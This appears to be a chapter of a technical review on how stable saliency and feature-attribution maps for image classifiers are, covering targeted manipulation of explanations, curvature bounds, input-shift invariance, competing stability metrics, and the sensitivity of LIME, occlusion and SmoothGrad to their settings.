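The searches so far mostly pushed a map away from its original without aiming for a particular result. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, asked whether a nearly invisible change could produce a map chosen in advance. They drew random pairs of ImageNet photographs and altered one photograph in each pair until its map resembled the other's. In their main example, the altered picture still shows a dog and the network classifies it as before, but its map resembles that of a cat picture.

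They did this for 100 images with each of six methods on VGG-16: the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, LRP with the z⁺-rule, and PatternAttribution. The new maps closely resembled their targets, and the altered photographs closely resembled the originals, as measured by SSIM, Pearson correlation and mean squared error. No image changed class. For every method, the median distance between all the class probabilities before and after the change was about 0.001. Results on ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121 were comparable.

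The targeted result is stronger than the untargeted one. The untargeted result is that some small δ makes E(x + δ) very different from E(x), while the targeted result is that for each of many maps t, some small δ makes E(x + δ) ≈ t. An uncontrolled change may produce a scattered map that a user would distrust, but a map taken from a real photograph has the texture and shape of an ordinary explanation, so a user cannot detect the change from the map alone. The targeted result also means that the image's visible content and the network's output together do very little to determine the map.

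Dombrowski and colleagues describe the target as arbitrary. Nearly all of their targets were maps of other photographs, but one spelled out a sentence stating that the explanation had been manipulated. They set no fixed limit ε and measured how similar the images were afterwards, so the size of their changes is not directly comparable to the 8 steps in the earlier study.

Guided backpropagation and LRP with the z⁺-rule are on the list even though their maps hardly respond to new weights in the later layers. Guided backpropagation's map also barely changed when Nie and colleagues imperceptibly altered an image of a panda, but that alteration was aimed at the prediction. A change aimed at the map has a different worst case, so a method can be stable under one kind of change and not the other. The result also limits the idea that guided backpropagation copies the image, because a copy of a dog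 photograph would still show a dog after a change too small to see.

Neither study tested Grad-CAM, although Sarpong and Commey include it in their summary of both. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) repeated the untargeted and targeted searches on ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50. It found that smoothed maps, such as SmoothGrad's, changed less on most measures than gradient and integrated gradients maps did.

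In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) still treat the sensitivity of explanations to small input changes as an unsolved problem. They report that the degree of sensitivity depends strongly on how the network was trained.

### How constant must the output be?

The definition of W(x) requires only that the predicted class stays the same, which is a weak condition. If a network's confidence in "malignant" falls from 99% to 51%, the class is unchanged, but the network has come close to the opposite answer and its map probably should change. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, therefore count two inputs as similar only if the score of the predicted class is also nearly the same:

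|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ τ and ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ρ

where τ and ρ are small limits on the change in the score and in the image.

The original results hold up fairly well against this objection. Ghorbani and colleagues saw no significant change in confidence, and Dombrowski and colleagues held all the class probabilities nearly constant. The scores used to compute the probabilities can still change when the probabilities barely do. With two classes, increasing the score difference from 7 to 10, or by almost half, raises the probability only from 0.9991 to 0.99995. In their comparison of different networks, however, Dombrowski and colleagues also kept the scores approximately constant.

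Random noise can also change the predicted class. In one example from Kiourti and colleagues, noise drawn uniformly between −0.05 and 0.05 changed the class in about half of the noisy copies, and widening the range to ±0.06 raised this to 85%. An experimenter who keeps only the copies with the original class would then average over a small, unusual subset.

### Which kind of change matters to whom

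A clinician mostly needs to know how heatmaps respond to chance variation, such as differences in noise, radiation dose and patient movement, rather than to changes designed to spoil them. In *Evaluating Explainability*, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (2026) recommend checking stability under such chance variation before anything else. They used a lesion detector and 150 synthetic mammograms to test two methods that build coarse heatmaps from a convolutional network's activations. As they varied the radiation dose and rotated the images, the similarity of the heatmaps fluctuated notably while the detector's accuracy remained stable.

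Individual predictions can change even when accuracy over a set of images is stable, so some of the heatmaps may have changed for good reason. Some of the rotations were also large, up to 50 degrees in the example shown. Still, testing these changes is closer to a clinician's problem than searching for the worst δ. An average over scans is not enough for clinical use, however. If nine heatmaps in ten stay identical and the tenth moves to another organ, the average looks excellent, but the tenth patient's doctor may investigate the wrong place.

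The worst case matters to a clinician if someone could tamper with the images. Ghorbani and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses a saliency map to decide where to take a biopsy.

An auditor's main concern is the worst case. A lender might submit explanations as evidence that its model ignores a protected characteristic. The lender benefits if the maps appear to support that claim, and it may control which inputs the auditor sees. Reliability under random noise is little evidence of reliability on inputs that someone has selected, and the targeted experiments show that a misleading map can look ordinary.

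An auditor can show that a map is fragile by finding a small input change that alters it, but failing to find one does not prove that the map is stable. Proving stability requires an upper bound on W(x), which *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst Case Attribution Deviations* (2023) derives for a given network and image. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) offers a related guarantee, that no change within a set distance of the image alters the certified map. Both guarantees concern changes to the input of a fixed model, but a model can also be built to give misleading explanations.

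## Does an unstable explanation mean the method is at fault?

Two nearly identical images can get very different maps either because the method misdescribes the network or because the network works differently on the two images. If the network works differently, the same map would be wrong for at least one of them.

### Two correct gradients

In the earlier example f(x) = max(x₁, x₂), the gradient is unstable but correct. At (1.00, 0.99), raising x₁ by 0.001 raises the output by 0.001, while raising x₂ by 0.001 changes nothing, so the correct gradient is (1, 0). At (0.99, 1.00), which is only 0.014 away and has the same output, only raising x₂ changes the output, so the correct gradient is (0, 1).

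For positive inputs, x₂ can pass through a ReLU unit too, which gives a network with two units:

f(x) = ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Both units are active at (1.00, 0.99), but the unit for x₁ − x₂ is off at (0.99, 1.00). The gradient changes because the network computes the same output differently at these two points.

Other methods do not always give explanations that jump. If absent features are set to zero, the Shapley values change only slightly between the two points, from (0.505, 0.495) to (0.495, 0.505). At the first point, x₁ adds 1.00 to the output when it arrives first and 0.01 when it arrives second, and its Shapley value is the average of the two. Integrated gradients with baseline (0, 0) does jump, from (1.00, 0) to (0, 1.00), because the feature that is larger at the input is also larger along the whole path from the baseline, so it receives all of the attribution. The instability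 therefore depends on both the function and what the method measures.

### Curvature limits how fast a gradient can turn

For a smooth function, a small change δ in the input changes the gradient by about

∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x) ≈ Hδ

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. A linear model has H = 0, so its gradient map never changes. In a ReLU network, H is zero everywhere except at the kinks, where it does not exist. The formula therefore misses the jumps, and theorists analyse networks with softplus units instead:

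softplus(z) = (1/β) · log(1 + exp(βz))

The larger β is, the closer this function is to ReLU.

Dombrowski and colleagues used such networks to explain why they could change a map while the output stayed the same. All inputs with the same output form a surface, like a contour line on a hiking map, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it turns the gradient a long way. Let n(x) be the gradient divided by its length, which leaves the relative importance of the pixels unchanged. For two points p and p₀ on the same surface, they proved that

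‖n(p) − n(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ| · d(p, p₀) ≤ βC · d(p, p₀)

Here λ is the largest curvature of the surface in the neighbourhood, d(p, p₀) is the length of the shortest path along the surface between p and p₀, and C is a constant that depends on the weights. The proof bounds the second derivatives by β times a constant, divides by the length of the gradient to get the curvature, and adds up the turning along the path. It requires the gradient to have a minimum length throughout the neighbourhood. Where the output is nearly flat, C is large and the bound is weak.

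For max(x₁, x₂), the surface where the output is 1 has a right-angled corner at (1, 1). The path along this surface from (1.00, 0.99) to (0.99, 1.00) goes up 0.01 to the corner, then left 0.01. The gradient turns by 90 degrees at the corner, so no finite curvature can bound the change.

Replacing the ReLU for x₁ − x₂ with softplus smooths the corner, and the largest curvature becomes β/√2. With β = 10 this is about 7.1, so the normalized gradient can change by at most 0.10 over a path of length 0.014. The unnormalized gradient goes from (0.525, 0.475) to (0.475, 0.525). With β = 100 the bound is about 1.0, and the unnormalized gradient goes from (0.73, 0.27) to (0.27, 0.73).

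The bound is tight in this example, but it is probably very loose for a deep network, because C multiplies the sizes of the weights in all the layers. Ghorbani and colleagues derive a similar bound and warn that such bounds are rarely tight. An upper bound also can't prove that large changes occur, so that evidence comes from the experiments. The theorem covers only the gradient. Dombrowski and colleagues suspect that something similar holds for guided backpropagation and LRP, but they have not proved it.

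### Why images are so exposed

Ghorbani and colleagues attribute much of the fragility to the number of input values. They start with a single unit, S(x) = g(w · x), where g is a smooth nonlinear function. Its gradient is g′(w · x) · w, and a small change δ in the input changes every score by the same relative amount, approximately

(w · δ) · g″(w · x) / g′(w · x)

The worst change moves every feature by ε in the direction given by the sign of its weight. If the weight vector has length 1 and its d weights are equal, the effect of this change is proportional to ε√d, while moving each feature up or down by ε at random typically has an effect proportional to ε.

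This argument has an important gap, because every score changes by the same factor and so the ranking of the features stays the same. Ghorbani and colleagues scaled each map to sum to 1 in their experiments, and on that scale the single-unit model would show no fragility.

A change in the ranking needs at least two units with different weight vectors. The gradient is then a mixture,

v₁ · g′(w₁ · x) · w₁ + v₂ · g′(w₂ · x) · w₂

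where v₁ and v₂ are the output weights, and a small input change can alter the proportions. In the max function, the weight vectors are (0, 1) and (1, −1). When the unit for x₁ − x₂ switches on, it adds (1, −1) to (0, 1), which gives (1, 0).

Having several units also explains how the map can change while the prediction does not. With a single unit, the input change that most alters the gradient also most alters the score. Ghorbani and colleagues analysed a two-layer network whose units have weight vectors at right angles to each other. In that network, the change that most alters the map is along one unit's weight vector, while the change that most alters the score is along a combination of all of them. They also measured the angle between the two directions for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and described the directions as orthogonal.

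The claim that fragility grows with dimension depends partly on how the pixels are scaled. Ghorbani and colleagues assume that the length of x stays fixed as d grows, so typical pixel values shrink in proportion to 1/√d. If ε shrinks at the same rate, ε√d stays constant. But the ratio between the worst change and a random one is about √d however the pixels are scaled.

### The case for blaming the network

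Ghorbani and colleagues conclude that the maps are vulnerable but the methods are not broken. A gradient map measures how sensitive the network is at one exact input. If the input changes slightly, the new map measures sensitivity at a different point, and both maps are correct. In their view, the maps differ because the network itself is fragile.

Theory suggests that an explanation's stability depends on both the network and the method. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022) proved in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* that a smooth network guarantees a minimum level of stability for several methods, including SHAP and RISE. For SmoothGrad, *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) bounds the explanation's rate of change by the network's largest gradient divided by 2σ, where σ is the width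 of the noise. The bound is therefore looser for steeper networks and tighter when the noise is wider.

The defence works best for the plain gradient, because we can check a gradient map against an exact definition. It is much weaker for guided backpropagation and LRP, whose maps Dombrowski and colleagues also manipulated. These methods use rules to pass signals back through the network, and nobody has identified a property of the network that the resulting maps measure exactly, so we have no basis for saying that the maps from before and after the manipulation are both correct.

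Even a correct gradient may be the wrong thing to show a user. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) ask whether an explanation should be stable when the model is not. They imagine a classifier that uses both the object and some background noise, where the relevant noise differs from image to image. Someone debugging the classifier probably wants to see the noise, because it affects the output. But to understand what the classifier has learned about the object, a user needs to see the parts that matter consistently across similar images. They argue that an explanation for this purpose may need to be more stable than the model.

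### A change that leaves the function intact

In some cases the network cannot be responsible. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, added the same vector m to every image and corrected the biases of the network's first layer to compensate:

x₂ = x₁ + m and b₂ = b₁ − w · m

Each unit in the first layer then receives the same value as before, since w · x₂ + b₂ = w · x₁ + b₁. The weights, outputs and gradients are unchanged. Kindermans and colleagues argue that the map should not change either, a requirement they call input invariance.

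Gradient times input can fail even for a model with one weight. Suppose the weight is 2 and there is no bias. At x = 3, the output is 6 and gradient times input is 2 × 3 = 6. If we add 10 to every input and set the bias to −20 to compensate, the same example has x = 13 and the output is still 26 − 20 = 6, but gradient times input rises to 2 × 13 = 26.

Kindermans and colleagues ran the test on an MNIST network with three layers of 1,024 units each. They subtracted 1 from every pixel, so that black went from 0 to −1 and white from 1 to 0. Both versions of the network were 98.3% accurate. The gradient and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for the two versions, but the maps from gradient times input, LRP, and integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros changed. In the shifted version, a fully white pixel has the value 0, so gradient times input scores it zero, and the black background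 pixels can now receive nonzero scores.

They then chose the shift m so that the gradient times input map for one digit would show a hand-drawn cat, and limited the shift to 0.3 per pixel to keep the digit visible. The cat appeared in the maps from gradient times input, LRP and integrated gradients, but not in the map from PatternAttribution, which relies on covariances in the data that a constant shift does not change.

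### Should the baseline move too?

Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, objects that the experimenter should shift the baseline along with the data. In the one-weight example, this moves the baseline from 0 to 10, and integrated gradients again gives the original answer, (13 − 10) × 2 = 6. Kindermans and colleagues had also tried a black baseline, set to the lowest pixel value in the data, and it passed the test when every pixel shifted equally. Tan points out that the comparison is unfair because the black baseline moves with the data while the zero baseline stays fixed. When Tan moved the zero baseline as well, the map stayed the same.

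Later work on attribution theory states the requirement the same way. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) holds that a feature's attribution should not depend on its zero point or units, so a temperature should get the same credit in Celsius as in Fahrenheit. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) specifies that this applies when the input, the baseline and the model are all converted together. For example, if a model's output is twice the temperature in Celsius and the baseline is 0 °C, a reading of 20 °C gets a score of 40. In Fahrenheit, the reading is 68, the baseline is 32 and the slope is 2/1.8, so the score is again 40. If the baseline is left at 0 after the conversion, the score becomes 75.6, because 0 °F is much colder than 0 °C.

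Tan reports that moving the baseline did not help when the shift varied across the image, forming a cross. This is surprising because the algebra works for any m. If f₂(x + m) = f₁(x) for every x, the gradients along the shifted and original paths are the same, and so are the distances from the baseline. The maps can therefore differ only if that equality fails. A convolutional layer, for instance, has one bias per filter, so it cannot cancel a shift that differs from pixel to pixel, though it is not clear that this caused Tan's result.

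Integrated gradients is not at fault, provided the user chooses the baseline by its meaning rather than its numeric value. After the MNIST shift, an image of zeros is white instead of black, so a map with that baseline measures each pixel's contribution relative to a white image. This defence does not apply to gradient times input or the version of LRP that Kindermans and colleagues tested, because both formulas fix the reference at zero. For these methods, the way the data are coded affects the map even though it does not affect the network's output.

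Failing the shift test is separate from being fragile. The plain gradient passes the test, even though a small change to an image can greatly alter its map. When Ghorbani and colleagues searched for image changes that would disrupt the maps, those from integrated gradients changed least, although that method can fail the shift test.

The method is also responsible when its map varies between runs on the same input and network, as happens with methods that sample at random. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2026) runs a method many times and counts how many of its top features have clearly separated scores. If the scores of the third and fourth features overlap from run to run, their order means little.

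### What the stability measures compare

Researchers have proposed several scores for stability, and these differ in which changes they excuse. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola divide the change in the map by the change in the input, and take the worst case among nearby inputs:

L(x) = max ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all x′ within a distance ε of x

This is a local version of the Lipschitz constant. Many explanation methods are not differentiable, so the worst x′ must be estimated by a search with a limited number of trials, and the result is a lower bound. For one photograph of a bull mastiff, the search found a change that moved the predicted probability only from 0.7308 to 0.7307 but produced a very different gradient map.

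For the two points of the max function, the map changes by √2 and the input by 0.014, so the ratio is 100. Two points closer to the tie give a higher ratio, without limit. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, point out that the Lipschitz estimate can be infinite for gradients of ReLU networks. They drop the division and call the result **max-sensitivity**:

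SENS(x) = max ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖, over all x′ within a distance r of x

Yeh and colleagues define max-sensitivity as the largest change in an explanation between an input x and any nearby input x′. It is finite whenever the attribution scores are bounded. For the gradient of max(x₁, x₂) near the tie x₁ = x₂, it is √2 however close x and x′ are. Yeh and colleagues estimate it by sampling x′ at random, which for images will usually miss the largest change. The definition also does not require x′ to have the same predicted class as x, so it can count a justified change in the explanation as instability.

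Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, object that such measures assume the model behaves the same way on similar inputs. They trained a small network to separate two rings of points and found neighbouring inputs with the same predicted class but very different hidden activations. In their view, an explanation should change in such a case. They propose three ratios, each with the relative change in the map on top:

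max ‖(E(x) − E(x′)) / E(x)‖ / (change in the model or its input), over nearby x′ with the same predicted class

**Relative input stability** divides the relative change in the explanation by the relative change in the input. **Relative representation stability** divides it by the relative change in a hidden layer's activations, and **relative output stability** by the change in the output scores. A high value on any of the three means the explanation is unstable. A small constant replaces any divisor close to zero.

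The two points of the max function, with hidden activations (0.99, 0.01) and (1.00, 0), show how much the choice matters.

| Measure | What it divides the map's change by | Divisor for the max function |
|---|---|---|
| Local Lipschitz estimate | Distance between the inputs | 0.014 |
| Max-sensitivity | Nothing | None |
| Relative input stability | Relative change in the input | 0.014 |
| Relative representation stability | Relative change in the hidden activations | 1.00 |
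| Relative output stability | Change in the output | 0, replaced by the small constant |

The change in the map is about 70 times smaller relative to the change in the hidden activations than relative to the change in the input. By relative representation stability, the gradient is therefore largely not at fault, because one of the two units switched off. By relative output stability, it fails severely, because the output did not change at all.

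Dividing by activations can give the same maps different stability scores, because two networks can compute the same function with different hidden layers. Dividing by E(x) is also a problem when a feature's score is zero, as it is in this example.

Agarwal and colleagues tested six explanation methods and a random control on three tabular datasets on credit, bail and income, using 100 test points per dataset and 50 altered copies of each point. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad was the most stable by the two measures that use the model's behaviour, ahead of the other methods by 12.7% on average. Scores were lowest for relative input stability, but we can infer little about the methods from this because the three measures have different divisors.

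### A constant map is perfectly stable

All these measures give a perfect score to a method that returns the same map for every input. Yeh and colleagues therefore pair max-sensitivity with a measure of faithfulness, which they call **infidelity**:

INFD(x) = average of (I · E(x) − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²

Here I is a change to the input, drawn from a distribution that the user chooses. The term I · E(x) is the map's prediction of how much the output drops when we subtract I from x, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual drop. A constant map usually predicts these drops badly.

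Suppose the input to the max function is (1.00, 0.99), and the perturbation I removes x₁ alone, x₂ alone or both, with equal probability. The output drops by 0.01, 0 and 1.00, respectively. The gradient (1, 0) predicts drops of 1.00, 0 and 1.00, so it greatly overestimates the effect of removing x₁ alone.

| Map at (1.00, 0.99) | Infidelity when features are removed | Change in the map at (0.99, 1.00) |
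|---|---|---|
| Gradient, (1, 0) | 0.33 | 1.41 |
| Equal shares, (½, ½) | 0.16 | 0 |
| Blank, (0, 0) | 0.33 | 0 |

The equal shares are more stable than the gradient and, by this measure, more faithful. The blank map is also stable but no more faithful than the gradient. For changes of 0.001, however, the gradient predicts every drop exactly and so has an infidelity of zero, while the equal shares are wrong about each feature. Yeh and colleagues prove more generally that as changes to single features become smaller, the map with the lowest infidelity approaches the gradient.

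This partly settles the dispute. Removing x₁ has nearly the same effect at both points, lowering the output by 0 at (0.99, 1.00) and by 0.01 at the other, yet the gradient predicts drops of 0 and 1.00. The instability is therefore an error of the method for someone who wants to know the effect of removing a feature. For someone who wants to know the effect of a tiny change, the gradient should change, because the effects themselves differ between the two points. Yeh and colleagues similarly show that if a map is much more sensitive than the function around an input, its infidelity must be large somewhere nearby. Sarpong and Commey describe the real conflict as one between faithfulness at a single point and average faithfulness over a neighbourhood.

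The experiments of Yeh and colleagues show no fixed relation between stability and faithfulness. They constructed a map to minimize infidelity when square patches are removed from an image, so its low infidelity is expected. On MNIST it had both the lowest infidelity and the lowest max-sensitivity of the methods they compared. On ImageNet it again had the lowest infidelity, at 0.04 compared with 0.15 to 0.25 for the other methods, but it had the highest max-sensitivity, at 1.33. Choosing the most stable map on ImageNet would therefore have meant rejecting the one that best predicted the effect of removing patches.

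### Inputs that the network scores alike

In December 2025, Kiourti and colleagues tried to measure the stability of a method separately from the weaknesses of the network. As described earlier, they count two inputs as similar only if the network gives the predicted class nearly the same score for both. Their measure, output similarity-based robustness, is the average distance between the map of an image and the maps of similar images:

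OSR(x) = average of ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖, over similar inputs x′

A generative adversarial network, trained separately for each image, produces the similar inputs. Its generator creates images, and its discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The real images are about 1,500 copies of the original, which keeps the generated images close to it. Extra terms in the training objective keep the predicted class the same and let its score differ from the original score by at most δ. Training takes about 46 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and three minutes for a chest X-ray.

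They compared eight methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays, though one method was too slow to run on the X-rays. For each dataset they trained one network properly and stopped training another after one or two passes through the data. The CIFAR-10 networks were 83.9% and 56.9% accurate, and the X-ray networks were 94.5% and 76.5% accurate.

An older sensitivity measure ranked the methods differently for the good and the bad network. On CIFAR-10, integrated gradients was the least stable method for the good network but the fourth most stable for the bad one. On the X-rays, guided backpropagation fell from third place to last. The new measure ranked the methods in the same order for both networks on every dataset. Kiourti and colleagues take this as evidence that it measures the method rather than the network.

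That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The formula does not rescale the maps, so a method whose scores are ten times as large gets a distance ten times as large for the same relative change. Unless the maps are first put on a common scale, these differences in score size could keep the methods in the same order regardless of the network's behavior.

The limit δ is also generous. The examples use δ = 5, measured on the scores before the network converts them into probabilities. With two classes, lowering the score difference from 7 to 2 reduces the predicted probability from 99.9% to 88%. The network may therefore be noticeably less sure about some of the "similar" inputs, and the map should perhaps change for those.

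The max function raises a more basic problem. Its two points are very close together and have identical outputs, so they count as similar under the new definition. The measure would therefore penalize the method for the jump in the gradient, even though both gradients are correct. Comparing hidden activations, as Agarwal and colleagues do, would remove most of this penalty.

Kiourti and colleagues also compared stability with fidelity, which they measured as the correlation between the total score of a random set of pixels and the drop in output after removing them. SmoothGrad was the second most stable method but had the lowest fidelity, while integrated gradients and gradient times input were less stable and had higher fidelity. Choosing a method for stability alone would have meant using the least faithful one or one close to it.

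It may be impossible to score the stability of a network or a method on its own. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, compared three chest X-ray classifiers of almost equal accuracy using relatives of Grad-CAM. InceptionV3 had the most stable maps with LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 did with Grad-CAM++. They want developers to name the explanation method when they submit stability results to regulators, since a different method could reverse the ranking of the networks.

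## Are explanations made by perturbing the input more reliable?

Perturbation-based methods compute their maps only from a network's outputs on altered inputs, so any layer that affects those outputs can affect the map. They therefore avoid a fault of guided backpropagation, whose maps hardly depend on the later layers.

Perturbation methods require choices that a plain gradient does not. The user must decide which parts of the input to alter, what to replace them with, how far to move from the original and how many altered copies to make. Each choice can change the explanation even when the image and the network stay the same.

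### What can vary in LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion

Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, divide LIME for images into five steps, and most of them can introduce instability.

1. A segmentation algorithm divides the image into super-pixels, or segments. Another algorithm, another number of segments or a slight change in the image can move the borders. A dog's head may then fall into two segments instead of one, and the two have to share its score.
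2. LIME makes altered copies of the image, each with a random set of segments removed. By default, it fills a removed segment with the segment's mean colour. The random draw and the fill colour can both affect the result.
3. LIME weights the copies by their closeness to the original. The width of this weighting determines how much the heavily altered copies count.
4. The network classifies every copy. This step adds no variation of its own.
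5. A weighted linear fit gives the attributions. If the output is far from linear, the coefficients depend more on which copies LIME happened to draw.

The random draw matters because LIME samples so few of the possible copies. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) gives LIME's default settings as 50 segments and 1,000 copies, but 50 segments allow about 10¹⁵ combinations.

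Like LIME, KernelSHAP fits a linear model to randomly chosen combinations of features, and it usually needs images to be divided into segments. A formula fixes its weights, so there is no kernel width to choose, but the user still has to decide what replaces an absent feature. Occlusion covers every patch in turn, with no randomness, so repeated runs give the same map. That map depends on the patch size, the distance between patches and the fill colour.

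### The width of the neighbourhood

The function max(x₁, x₂) shows how much the width matters. Its gradient jumps from (1, 0) at the point (1.00, 0.99) to (0, 1) at (0.99, 1.00). Suppose we instead add independent Gaussian noise of width σ to both features, record the output for many noisy copies and fit a line. At (1.00, 0.99), the fitted weight of x₁ is

Φ(0.01 / (σ√2))

where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution, the probability that a standard normal number falls below a given value. The weight of x₂ is one minus this, and at the other point the two weights swap.

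| Noise width σ | Weights at (1.00, 0.99) | Change in the weights at (0.99, 1.00) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | (1.00, 0.00) | 1.41 |
| 0.01 | (0.76, 0.24) | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | (0.53, 0.47) | 0.08 |

With very narrow noise, x₁ is the larger feature in almost every copy, so the fit reproduces the gradient and its jump. With wide noise, each feature is the larger one about half the time, so the weights hardly change between the two points.

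The width has a different effect when LIME removes features instead of adding noise. If an absent feature is set to zero, the function at (1.00, 0.99) outputs 1.00 with both features present, 1.00 with x₁ alone, 0.99 with x₂ alone and 0 with neither. A very narrow weighting gives almost no weight to the copy with both features missing, and the fit gives (0.01, 0), the same scores as occlusion. A very wide weighting counts all four copies equally and gives (0.505, 0.495), the Shapley values. A user could therefore conclude that neither feature matters much or that each supplies about half of the output, depending on a setting that researchers often leave at its default.

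### Why SmoothGrad and a form of LIME agree

*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* proves that SmoothGrad and the Gaussian version of LIME give the same explanation on average over infinitely many noisy copies of the input, provided both use the same noise. This holds even though LIME fits a linear model to the network's outputs and SmoothGrad averages its gradients.

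The argument takes two steps. When the noise in each feature is independent, the slope of the best-fitting line for feature i is a covariance divided by a variance:

cov(aᵢ, f(a)) / σ²

where a is a noisy copy of the input. A result called Stein's lemma states that for Gaussian noise, this covariance equals σ² times the average of ∂f/∂aᵢ. The σ² cancels, and what remains is the average gradient, which is SmoothGrad.

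For the max function, the gradient with respect to x₁ is 1 in the copies where x₁ is larger and 0 in the others, so its average is the probability that x₁ is larger. The difference between the two noise terms has standard deviation σ√2, which gives the formula above.

The agreement holds for a simplified method, which the paper calls C-LIME. C-LIME adds Gaussian noise to continuous features, gives every noisy copy the same weight and places no limit on the number of features in the explanation. The theorem does not apply to ordinary LIME on images, because that method removes whole segments of the image.

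It also describes the exact average, which users only estimate from a sample of noisy copies. With σ = 0.1 and 50 copies, SmoothGrad's weight for x₁ has a standard deviation of 0.07 across runs. Two runs on the same input typically differ by about 0.10, more than the 0.06 difference between the exact weights at the two points. With 1,000 copies, the standard deviation falls to 0.016.

C-LIME can need many more perturbed copies of the input than SmoothGrad. The number of copies that guarantees a given accuracy grows logarithmically with the number of features for SmoothGrad, but slightly faster than linearly for C-LIME. In the paper's experiments, both methods needed far fewer copies than these guarantees specify, and SmoothGrad still converged faster.

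The same paper gives the stability bound mentioned earlier, which limits the map's rate of change to the largest gradient divided by 2σ. This constant is too small. For the max function with σ = 0.1, it allows a change of at most 0.071 between the two points, but the actual change is 0.080. The inequalities in the proof support a bound twice as large, so wider noise still makes both methods more stable.

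For these two methods, stability in the long run depends on the width of the neighbourhood, not on whether they use derivatives or perturbations.

### A guarantee for methods that remove features

Methods that remove features have a theoretical advantage over the plain gradient. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, prove that for two inputs x and x′,

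‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ ≤ g · h · ‖x − x′‖

The factor g depends on the network and on how the method removes features. If the method replaces them with fixed baseline values, or with values drawn from the data regardless of the remaining features, g is L, the most the output can change per unit of change in the input. The factor h depends on how the method combines the outputs. For d features, h is 2√d for Shapley values and occlusion, and √d for RISE.

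This bound requires only that the network's output not change too fast. The corresponding bound for a gradient map requires the same of the gradient, but in a ReLU network the gradient jumps at every kink. For the max function, L is 1 and d is 2, so the Shapley values can change by at most 2√2 × 0.014, or 0.04, between the two points. They actually change by 0.014, while the gradient changes by 1.41.

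The guarantee is much weaker for a real classifier, because L can be very large for a deep network. Lin and colleagues say their bounds are often overly conservative. h is about 14 with 50 fixed segments, but 776 when every colour value of a 224 × 224 photograph is a separate feature.

LIME has no such simple factor, because h depends on its weighting and other details of the fit. Occlusion and Shapley values are special cases of LIME, so one could apply the bound in those cases. But the bound would still assume that the segments stay fixed, and LIME usually recomputes them for every image. If a small change in the image moves a segment border, the map can change sharply even though the network's output barely changes.

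The way a method combines the model's outputs also affects how much errors in individual outputs change the map. Lin and colleagues treat the outputs for all 2ᵈ combinations of d features as a vector. They show that when this vector moves, the Shapley values move by at most √(2/d) times that distance, and the occlusion scores by up to √(d + 1) times. For 50 segments, these factors are 0.2 and 7.1. The factor is smaller for Shapley values because they average over many combinations, whereas each occlusion score depends on just two outputs.

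### LIME did worse than gradients in the 2018 comparison

In the first broad comparison, the perturbation-based methods did worse. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola computed their local Lipschitz estimate for 100 MNIST digits with LIME, SHAP, occlusion and four methods that pass signals back through the network. Small changes to the image significantly affected all seven methods, LIME the most. When they added Gaussian noise to a digit, the predicted probability barely changed, but the LIME and occlusion maps sometimes changed dramatically.

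They attribute LIME's result to the few large segments that make up its explanations. When a segment enters or leaves an explanation, the score of every pixel in that segment changes at once. They conclude that perturbation-based methods are more prone to instability than gradient-based ones.

The search for a damaging change used 40 trials for LIME and SHAP instead of 200, because these methods are slow. The shorter search should have made them look more stable, so it cannot explain LIME's poor result.

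Randomness in an explanation method can raise its Lipschitz estimate, because run-to-run noise counts as part of the change in the map unless the experimenter fixes the random draw. If one score varies by 0.10 between runs and the two inputs are 0.014 apart, the estimate is about 7 even for a method that does not respond to the input. A high estimate for LIME can therefore reflect too few perturbed copies of the image as well as real sensitivity to the image.

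Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also found that LIME and SHAP gave unstable explanations for random forests, which combine many decision trees, on tabular data. A random forest's output jumps whenever a feature crosses one of the forest's thresholds, so no finite L exists and the guarantee of Lin and colleagues does not apply. Some of the instability in these experiments probably came from the models.

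### Changing only the settings

In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) isolated the effect of the settings by keeping each of 1,735 ImageNet photographs unchanged. They varied one setting at a time and compared each new map with the map from a reference setting. The table gives the average SSIM.

| What changed | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| LIME: random seed only | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Occlusion: patches of 5 to 53 pixels, compared with 29 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
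| Occlusion: patches of 52 and 54 pixels, compared with 53 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| SmoothGrad: 100 to 800 noisy copies, compared with 50 | 0.64 | 0.79 |

Rerunning LIME with a different random seed changed its map more than a large change in patch size changed the occlusion map. The seed is unrelated to the image or the network, so a user has no reason to prefer one of these LIME maps to another. The SmoothGrad figures show that a gradient-based method with settings can also be sensitive to them.

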